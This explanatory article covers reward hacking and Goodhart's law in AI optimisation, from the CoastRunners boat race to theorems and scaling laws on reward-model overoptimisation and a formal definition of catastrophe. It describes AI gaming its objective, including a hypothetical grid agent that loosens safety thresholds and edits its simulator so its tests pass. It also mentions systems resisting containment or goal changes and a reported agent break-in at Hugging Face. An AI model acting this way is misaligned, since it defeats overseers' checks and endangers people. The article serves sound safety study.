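# How an AI system pursuing the wrong objective could cause a catastrophe, and why no single country contains the risk

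## What is a catastrophe caused by optimisation?

A catastrophe caused by optimisation is a disaster that an AI system brings about by effectively pursuing an objective that only partly matches what people want. The objective is a quantity that someone has given the system to make as large as possible. The system finds and takes actions that score very highly but damage things the objective left out. No one intends the harm, and the system does not malfunction. "Catastrophe" here means harm that is at least on the scale of a major disaster and that people cannot readily undo. This excludes the loss of an afternoon's work, for example, or a large loss that an insurer can make good.

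### The boat race and the basic terms

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes the usual small example, a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that earn points more likely. Human players understand the aim as finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race anyway, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

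The program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The program is an optimiser, a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some objective. (Strictly, most of the searching took place during training, and the finished program carried out what the search had found, but the word covers both.) The objective is the game's score, which is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the researchers cared about, which was winning races. Misspecification is the gap between the score and that goal. Researchers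 call the circling reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy by a route that the designers did not intend.

The circling was an excellent way of earning points, not a bug. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as an aid to learning, a reward for steps on the way to the goal, and warns that such aids can change which behaviour is optimal. Under this scoring, the optimal behaviour had become going in circles.

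Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write the same structure down in general form. Let $r^*$ be a function that scores outcomes as the designers would, and $\hat{r}$ the proxy. A very capable system picks the policy (its whole way of acting) with the highest expected proxy reward:

$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} \rho^*(o \mid \pi)\,\hat{r}(o)$$

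Here $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to outcome $o$ in the real environment. People get the expected value of $r^*$ under the chosen policy, but $r^*$ influences the choice only to the extent that $\hat{r}$ happens to reflect it.

Designers can try to write a better $\hat{r}$, which would probably have worked for the boat. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, as might training the program to imitate people, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. It also suggested inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that a program trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in a new setting where it is serious. A learned objective is still a proxy, and Marklund and colleagues observe that reward hacking often happens whether designers write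 the objective in code or fit it to data.

The AI systems that matter here are currently mostly agents built on language models. An agent takes actions through tools such as a web browser or a command line, over many steps and with little human direction. Nobody writes its objective down in one place. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, which gives it knowledge and skill but no particular job. They then apply reinforcement learning on scored tasks. For example, the model attempts a programming problem, an automatic test scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Finally, the user types an instruction.

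Proxies enter at more than one of these stages. A test stands in for working software, and a one-sentence instruction stands in for everything the user cares about. Marklund and colleagues say a coding agent's reward could come from the number of tests passed, a model fitted to human judgements, a written "constitution" of good behaviour, or a combination of these. After training, the agent may pursue something other than the score it was trained on.

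### Neither misuse nor malfunction

Suppose a coding agent maintains the software that runs a power grid. In this example from Marklund and colleagues, the agent's reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Such an agent could cause a blackout in several ways. An attacker could take it over and tell it to cut the power, which is misuse because a person wants the harm. The agent could write faulty code that trips a substation, which is malfunction because the system is bad at its job. Or, to extend the example, it could discover that one district with old cables accounts for most of the outages and disconnect that district permanently, because a place with no supply cannot suffer an interruption. The number of outages would then fall, and the agent would score well on the measure its owners chose.

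This last route requires competence. Marklund and colleagues point out that if the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it did before. If it acts at random, it may cause small hiccups, but it would need real competence even to get a proposed change past the engineers who review the code. This argument depends on that review. A clumsy program with direct control of heavy machinery can do a good deal of damage, so incompetent systems are safe only where something can block their harmful outputs before they take effect. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that a system needs some competence to do harm that people actively try to prevent.

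The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from AI, does not separate the boat race from ordinary breakdowns. It lists the race as Incident 65 under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and marks the intent as unintentional. Malicious actors and misuse have a separate heading.

Grouping these catastrophes with malfunctions or misuse is reasonable for some purposes, but it hides a difference in the remedy. Malfunctions tend to become rarer as systems become more capable, and controls on who may use a system and for what can reduce misuse. Neither remedy protects against a capable agent that pursues the wrong objective for an honest owner. Greater capability may make the problem worse, because it gives the agent more ways to score highly on that objective.

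The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the people most associated with this worry, suggested in 2003 that people could reduce the danger of clumsy wording by asking a highly intelligent machine to work out the real intention behind a request. A capable system may well understand that nobody wants the district cut off. But to act on that understanding, it must also have the objective of doing what people meant, and people have to give it that objective by the same imperfect methods.

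In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, draws a related contrast with industrial accidents. The damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not react to the clean-up, whereas a strategically capable system with a bad objective might work against the people trying to contain it. This is a stronger claim than any in the grid example, where the agent hides nothing and resists nobody, so it needs its own argument.

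Real incidents will not always fit a single category. An agent may pursue a badly chosen score through a security hole caused by a malfunction in other software, or on the instructions of a user who was half aware of the danger. The way to identify the main cause in such a case is to ask whether the harm would have happened if the objective had been right.

### Wiener, Minsky and Bostrom

The idea is older than any machine that could cause such a catastrophe. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, set it out in a December 1959 lecture that *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued against the view that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. As a counterexample, Wiener cited draughts programs that could beat their programmers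 after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

He then considered a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything else, including national survival. He also gave the everyday example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

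Wiener worried largely about speed. People can only correct a machine if they find out in time what it is doing, and a fast machine may finish before they do. In that situation, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The machine in his bottle factory example needs almost no intelligence. He thought the old prophecy of machines dominating their makers was coming nearer as machines improved, but he expected that for a long time the brain would remain better at some level.

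The second story concerns a machine that sets out to prove a theorem and converts the Earth into a computer to do it. People commonly credit it to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, though the attribution is doubtful. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly" began with him, and in its version the machine, asked to prove a famous conjecture about prime numbers, uses up all the matter in the solar system. The story is useful because proving a theorem has nothing to do with land, energy or people, and nobody could object to it as a goal. The destruction comes entirely from how the machine pursues the goal, because more computing power always helps a little. The story is weak as a prediction because it assumes a machine able to seize a planet and doesn't explain how it gained that ability.

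In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) argued informally that the more freedom we give a servant to choose its methods, the greater the risk that we find out too late that it misinterpreted our goals. If programs can make themselves more powerful, he wrote, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for their goals to come before ours.

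The best-known version is Bostrom's paperclip maker, which appears twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). The paper first uses it to illustrate that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Such a mind could exist with the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later, the paper uses it to illustrate an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

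Bostrom called the paper a "cartoonish sketch", and he was not predicting that an AI would pursue paperclips. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the goal serves as an illustration because nobody is likely to build an AI with that goal and because it carries little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Bostrom's paper ends by recommending that superintelligence be developed as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could help prevent other disasters.

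These stories show that an innocent goal can lead to a terrible outcome without any malice. They are not evidence that such an outcome will happen, because each story assumes that its machine has the power that makes it dangerous.

### The argument in four links

Stripped of bottles and paperclips, the case for concern is a chain:

1. The objective is imperfect. It omits, or measures badly, something that people care about.
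2. The system optimises that objective strongly, in training or in action, and so finds high-scoring options that its designers did not foresee.
3. The system acquires the means to pursue those options on a large scale, such as access to other computers, money, or freedom from interruption.
4. The effects are large and hard to reverse.

The boat race involves only the first half of the chain, an imperfect objective and strong optimisation. The program could not affect anything outside the game, and a new race could begin with every boat intact. The case is typical because most reward hacking in the research literature is benign, according to Marklund and colleagues, and designers can usually fix it by changing the objective. A long list of such cases is therefore good evidence for the first half of the chain but little evidence for the second.

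It helps to keep the four claims separate, because someone can accept any of them and reject the next. Carlsmith did this for a related argument, which he split into six premises, running from "it will become possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070" to "humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe". He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held, which came to roughly 5 percent for the whole argument. In May 2022 he raised that to more than 10 percent. He was estimating something narrower and worse, the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, so his figures do not apply to the four claims above, though his method does. A person who gives each of the four claims a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, should give the conclusion about 66 percent. At 70 percent for each claim, the conclusion falls to about 24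 percent. Small disagreements about the claims therefore become a large disagreement about the conclusion, and Carlsmith himself called his estimate highly unstable.

Each link raises a different kind of dispute. Hardly anybody claims to be able to write down everything people care about, so the dispute over imperfect objectives is about whether the gap between the objective and what people care about can be small enough, or designers can repair it soon enough, for it not to matter. The dispute over strong optimisation is about how trained systems work, because a language model might be closer to a bundle of habits than to a system that searches for the highest score. The dispute over acquiring the means involves a theoretical claim, instrumental convergence, that very different goals all make resources and continued operation worth having. There are now recorded cases too, including the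 July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

Whether the effects would be large and irreversible depends as much on people as on machines. It depends on how quickly anyone notices the problem, who has the authority to switch the system off, and whether what it has done can be reversed. Wiener's factory owner could have stopped the machine on any day of those six months, but he did not know that he needed to.

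## Why does pushing harder on an imperfect objective make the result worse?

People choose a proxy because it has so far tracked what they want. Exam marks usually rise with learning, for instance, and clicks with interest. But the relationship may break down once someone tries to raise the proxy directly. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

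The adage does not explain why this happens or how bad it can get. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the measure. The options with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky, so they are worth less than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
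- Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high scores arise only in conditions where nobody has checked the proxy. A wind gauge that reads too low in extreme winds is a good guide to storm damage on most days but a bad one in a hurricane.
- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the measure but teaches nobody anything.
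- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone else, with other goals, exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

These mechanisms often operate together. Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable because every inexact measure contains some error, but it is the easiest to allow for statistically. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation pushes it beyond the familiar range.

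### Two goods and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model what happens when an objective leaves something out. A version with two goods is enough to show how it works. Suppose an AI system runs a clinic with 10 units of staff time, which it divides between seeing new patients ($x$) and following up old ones ($y$). Both matter, and each extra unit of either is worth a little less than the last. The proxy counts only new patients:

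$$U(x,y)=\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}, \qquad x+y\le 10, \qquad \text{proxy}=x$$

| New patients (the proxy) | Follow-up | True value, square roots | True value, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

At the start, the clinic spends too little time on new patients, so moving a little time to them gains about twice as much value as it loses in follow-up. The proxy and the true value rise together until (5, 5). After that, the proxy keeps rising but the true value falls. At (8, 2) the true value is back at its starting level, and any further increase in the proxy leaves the clinic worse off than if the system had done nothing. The true value also falls faster as follow-up time shrinks, because the last units of follow-up are the most valuable.

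The system does not stop at (5, 5), because it can raise its score slightly by moving follow-up time to new patients as long as any follow-up time remains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this reasoning to prove that if the optimisation settles anywhere, every neglected good will be at its minimum there.

With square roots, the true value never falls below 3.16. The last column of the table uses $\ln x+\ln y$ instead, which makes some follow-up essential. As the proxy rises from 9.99 to 10, follow-up time approaches zero and the true value falls towards minus infinity.

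Their main theorem gives the general conditions for this. Let $s$ list everything people value about a state of the world, let $C(s)\le 0$ mean that the state is feasible, and let $U(s)$ be its true value. The proxy increases with everything it counts but leaves out at least one good. The first condition is that for every level of value $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\}$$

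is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. The other is that a neglected good can fall low enough. When both hold, full optimisation of the proxy eventually brings the true value down to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is. Compactness is also necessary. Without it, there is some proxy that a system could push to its limit while the true value kept returning to an acceptable level.

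Compactness usually results from diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, all of which compete for users' limited attention. When the proxy included only two of these, total value rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever two the designers picked.

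The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, a system that optimises it to the limit, and competition between the goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a system could raise the proxy without changing the neglected goods, every gain in a suitably built proxy would be a real gain. The harm comes from taking resources away from whatever the objective omits, so omitting a good does little harm if it does not compete with the others.

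### When large errors take over

A proxy may also take account of everything people want but get some of it wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure $M$ as the true goal $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

They treat optimisation as selection. A system considers many options and keeps those that score above a threshold. A higher threshold means stronger optimisation pressure. How this affects $G$ among the options kept depends on how common very large scoring errors are and whether they tend to inflate the scores of bad options.

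Suppose half of 2,000 computer programs work. A test gives each working program 1 point and each broken one 0, with an error of at most 0.2 either way. Every program that scores above 0.5 works, so raising the cutoff does no harm.

Now suppose the test has a fault that gives one program in a hundred a bonus of between a hundred and a million points, whether or not the program works. A threshold of 0.5 keeps 1,000 working programs and 10 broken ones. A threshold of 50 keeps only the 20 programs with a bonus, and 10 of those work. Raising the threshold cuts the success rate from 99 percent to 50 percent, the same as choosing at random.

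If instead only broken programs get the bonus, perhaps because only they tamper with the test, no program that scores above 50 points works.

The mathematical results follow this pattern. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values quickly become very rare, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if they become rare slowly, as with fortunes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a goal and an error that both follow the normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Above a high threshold $m$, the expected goal is approximately

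$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. If the error is independent of the goal ($c=0$) and the variances are 4 and 1, four-fifths of each extra point on the proxy is real. Selection therefore keeps helping. The correlation between proxy and goal does fade among the top options, but since the goal still rises, Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. They assume that the goal varies more than the error. Without that assumption, a strongly negative covariance could make the proxy point the wrong way from the beginning.

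Sometimes extra optimisation stops helping but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal cannot exceed 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the expected value of the goal levels off as selection gets stronger.

With an independent heavy-tailed error, the average goal rises, drops sharply and returns to what it would have been with no selection at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided that the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail:

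$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[G \mid M\ge m]=\mathbb{E}[G]$$

When the error has the heavier tail, extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, and an independent error carries no information about the goal. The paper's title overstates this result, since people end up with what they would have had without optimising. They lose the gains that milder optimisation had given them, and their effort is wasted. If the goal has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the top options.

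Optimising an imperfect objective gives a worse result than not optimising only if the objective's error is related to the goal, as with the broken programs that tamper with the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but very large errors are more common when that value is lower. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the goal falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal's lowest possible value is zero, and selection drives it to zero.

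In their example, all the errors are heavy-tailed, but the goal falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. So a heavier tail is not always more dangerous, and the relationship between error and goal matters at least as much as the tail's weight. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong Goodhart" to mean a negative correlation between the measure and the goal among the top options, which can still leave people no worse off than if nobody had optimised. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve the term for cases where the goal falls to its minimum.

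The clinic has this kind of harmful relationship because time spent on new patients reduces the time left for follow-up. The proxy therefore overstates the clinic's value most when there is no follow-up at all.

It is unclear which case applies to real AI systems. Kwa and colleagues examined two of the models that developers use to score chatbot answers. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and the distribution of scores looked approximately normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only small gains. This is some evidence for light-tailed errors, but they say that the independence their reassuring theorems require "seems to be violated in practice".

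Even a high correlation between proxy and goal gives little reassurance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much its past suggestions shape what users ask for. Across the possible settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest measured score got 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available setting would have achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this as compelling evidence about real systems. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that a correlation of 0.99 justifies selecting no more narrowly than about the top 14 percent, and that selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

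### Measuring the turn in language models

Experiments on language models show the same rise and fall. Chatbot developers commonly train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to score highly on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the quality of the answers changes as this training continues. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges.

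This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and checked the results against the gold model.

They tried two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. For both, the researchers measured how far the choice of answers had moved from the original chatbot's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With $d$ as its square root, these curves fitted the gold score:

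$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\alpha$ means bigger early gains, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

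Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so pushing harder on them did less damage. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger chatbot peaked at nearly the same distance as a smaller one, but the researchers tried only two sizes.

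Gao and colleagues interpreted the curves using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never make it fall, so they attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

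These were models of the GPT-3 generation. Later work has found the same general shape and has clarified the role of data, for which Gao and colleagues had no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly in line with

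$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $M$ is now the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. This explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller budget wastes possible gains and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data an expensive remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the limit on improvement by only about 41 percent.

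Different training methods have not removed the problem. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's preferences, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline when this training moves the chatbot far from its starting point. Larger models may help. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained this way over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. According to the survey, retraining a reward model on new human feedback also slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

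Some newer reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. A more accurate reward model is not necessarily a safer target, because it can judge ordinary answers correctly and still misjudge the strange ones that optimisation finds. Like earlier evaluations, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) separates a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the performance of the chatbot trained against it.

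One weakness of this evidence is that the gold model is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that their design cannot detect any gap between the labels and what people want. The chatbots were also small by current standards. Aouad and colleagues used one with 4 billion parameters, and it answered prompts rather than acting in the world over many steps.

### Can anyone locate the turning point in advance?

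*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell whether optimising an imperfect objective further will help or harm. Developers cannot write down everything people want, so the objective always contains an error, and training with limited data and computing power adds to it. The effect of further optimisation depends on how likely extreme values of the error are compared with extreme values of the goal. But measuring the error requires a mathematical description of the goal, which developers lack. The paper concludes that harmful over-optimisation is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, and that developers need a principled limit on how hard they optimise.

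Theory supports the point that knowing how noisy a measure is does not tell us how selective a system can be before the measure fails. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples with the same ratio of noise to signal, the measure can start to fail when a system selects about one option in a few hundred, or not until it selects one in four million, depending on the distribution of the goal.

However, people can often recognise a good answer even when they cannot define one, so a developer can pay them to judge samples of answers at intervals during training. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curves to predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes. In settings like theirs, developers can estimate the turning point by experiment and then watch for it.

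There may also be warning signs inside the chatbot. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. It also compares eight over-optimised answers with eight normal ones and finds clear differences in the chatbot's internal activity. Sixteen answers are too few to show that these differences could be used to detect over-optimisation in general.

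Sampling works less well when people cannot judge the result, or when the damage appears only after the sample is taken. It could also fail if the system learns to manipulate the check. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of this, and warned that their curves may not hold for models that are. Maier and colleagues' claim is therefore much stronger for an agent on a long and unfamiliar task than for a chatbot whose answers people can read.

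Calling active harm a "plausible default" goes further than the mathematics. Maier and colleagues interpret the results as showing that tail thickness is the main factor. But an independent heavy-tailed error only returns people to the average outcome, and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Establishing active harm as the default would require evidence that large errors usually favour bad outcomes. That seems likely where goods compete for the same resources or where a system can tamper with its own test, but the existence of an error doesn't imply it.

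They suggest stopping the optimisation early or restricting what the model can represent, but their own objection also applies to this remedy. Without an estimate of the turning point, nobody can tell whether a limit comes too late or gives up useful improvement for nothing.

### Lost value and disaster

The loss in Gao and colleagues' experiments was a drop in a score for answer quality. A chatbot trained past its peak might be long-winded or apologise too much, and its developer can go back to an earlier version. The clinic in the square-root example ends up about a quarter below where it started, which is bad but not catastrophic. Losses are unlimited only in the models where a neglected good can fall without limit or the goal has no minimum.

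*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses several papers on Goodhart's law, including those by Manheim and Garrabrant and by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and finds that none directly addresses which models would be informative about extinction-level harm. To show that lost value would lead to catastrophe, one must identify which good the objective neglects and how far it can fall before someone intervenes. Marklund and colleagues give a theorem about how much information an objective must contain to rule out catastrophic outcomes.

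## When does the loss become a catastrophe?

Whether optimising a proxy leaves people worse off depends partly on where they started. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$). The true value is $x+y$, but the proxy counts only happiness. Limited resources restrict the world to combinations with $2^x+2^y\le 20$, and neither good can fall below zero. Wherever the world starts, fully optimising the proxy leaves happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, for a true value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where the value was 6, but a slight gain if it started at (2, 2), where the value was 4.

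The damage is limited because beauty can fall only so far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that the true value would fall without limit if some neglected good could fall far enough, but Neth objects that the good might not be able to fall that far. Their compactness condition also excludes every measure of value that has a lowest point, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is one. A usable definition of catastrophe therefore has to work when losses are limited, and it needs something to compare the result with.

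Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy propose one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the paper that describes the coding agent on the power grid.

### The grid agent and two reference values

That agent's score depends on outages and simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but can let equipment keep running in a dangerous state. The simulation tests should reveal this, so the agent also edits the simulator until its code passes. The agent then scores well on both measures, even though the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

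Engineers who notice this trick can change the objective, perhaps by penalising any edit to the simulator. But Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, and they try to quantify the difficulty with a theorem.

The theorem is about consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. An outcome here is the whole future record of what the agent observes. For the grid agent, that means every prompt it receives, all the data it reads and every log. Values are on a scale where no outcome is worth more than 1. The definition of catastrophe uses two reference values:

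- The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best average result of acting without any specific information about the environment or about what people want. On the grid, doing nothing is a way of acting like this, and the power stays on.
- The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the average result when a fully capable agent pursues an objective that contains no information about what people want. An agent that reorganised the grid for some arbitrary purpose would have little reason to keep anyone's lights on, so this value is probably close to zero.

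The safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, lies somewhere between the two. When a fully capable agent maximises the designers' proxy, the average true value is $\hat V$, and the result is catastrophic if $\hat V < V^\dagger$.

This definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. It doesn't mention deaths, or whether people can repair the damage, and a threshold just below $V_0$ would turn a trivial loss into a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, addresses this problem of degree. In its example, a robot that knocks over a vase has made things worse than if nobody had deployed it, but has hardly caused a catastrophe. The paper compares the agent's performance with two revised reference values. Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what they would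 get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world whose contents were randomly rearranged at every moment.

Suppose the baseline is 0.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. The robot with the vase might leave the world at 0.7999. An agent that leaves it at 0.2 has undone three-quarters of the difference between the present world and a random one. Marklund and colleagues interpret such a drop as undoing the benefits of past human activity. They don't measure the loss against the worst possible outcome, because only a malicious agent would aim for that. People who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to the animals in it, but much less than they would if they set out to torture the animals.

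### How much must a safe objective contain?

The 2026 theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's wishes that a proxy must contain if it is to be safe. It measures this by the mutual information between the true values $r^*$ and the proxy $\hat r$, written $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)$. One bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Under assumptions that come up below, a proxy that achieves $\hat V \ge V^\dagger$ must satisfy

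$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_{o}\,p_{\text{att}}(o)}\;\, d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The attainability of an outcome, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$, is the probability that a capable agent trying to produce exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might be in. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The other factor is the KL divergence between flips of two weighted coins. One comes up heads with probability $V^\dagger$, and the other with probability $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value that an uninformed objective produces. The $\bar\sigma/2$ term allows for outcomes with negative value. If there are none, the proof works with $\bar V$ alone.

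Marklund and colleagues use a toy case to explain why the two factors multiply. Suppose, for example, that only one in a hundred outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe. Each outcome also carries one of a million labels, and only the outcomes with one particular label are attainable in the real environment. The designer has to choose the proxy before knowing which label that is. The agent knows the label and picks the attainable outcome that the proxy scores highest.

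To be safe half the time, the proxy needs a safe favourite under about half of the million labels. Guesswork would give it one under only 1 percent of them. For each label, raising the chance from 1 percent to 50 percent takes at least

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

so the whole proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A designer who wanted certainty would need about 6.6 bits per label.

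The divergence is large when safe outcomes are rare, because it takes more information to specify one. The attainability factor is large when the agent can seldom produce any given outcome. The proxy then has to rank a long list of safe outcomes, because the agent probably can't produce the first one.

### From a small file to an impossible one

The requirement of 2.3 million bits comes to about 290 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small photograph. The larger reward model that Kwa and colleagues examined has 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Most of that is not information about what people want, but a requirement of 290 kilobytes would hardly trouble a developer. The inputs must be far more extreme before the theorem becomes an obstacle. With the threshold still at 0.5:

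| $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ | Divergence | Requirement at attainability of 1 in a million | Requirement at 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 0.29 megabytes | 0.29 gigabytes |
| 1 in a million | 9 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in $10^{100}$ | 165 bits | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes |
| 1 in $2^{16\text{ trillion}}$ | 1 terabyte | 1 million terabytes | 1 billion terabytes |

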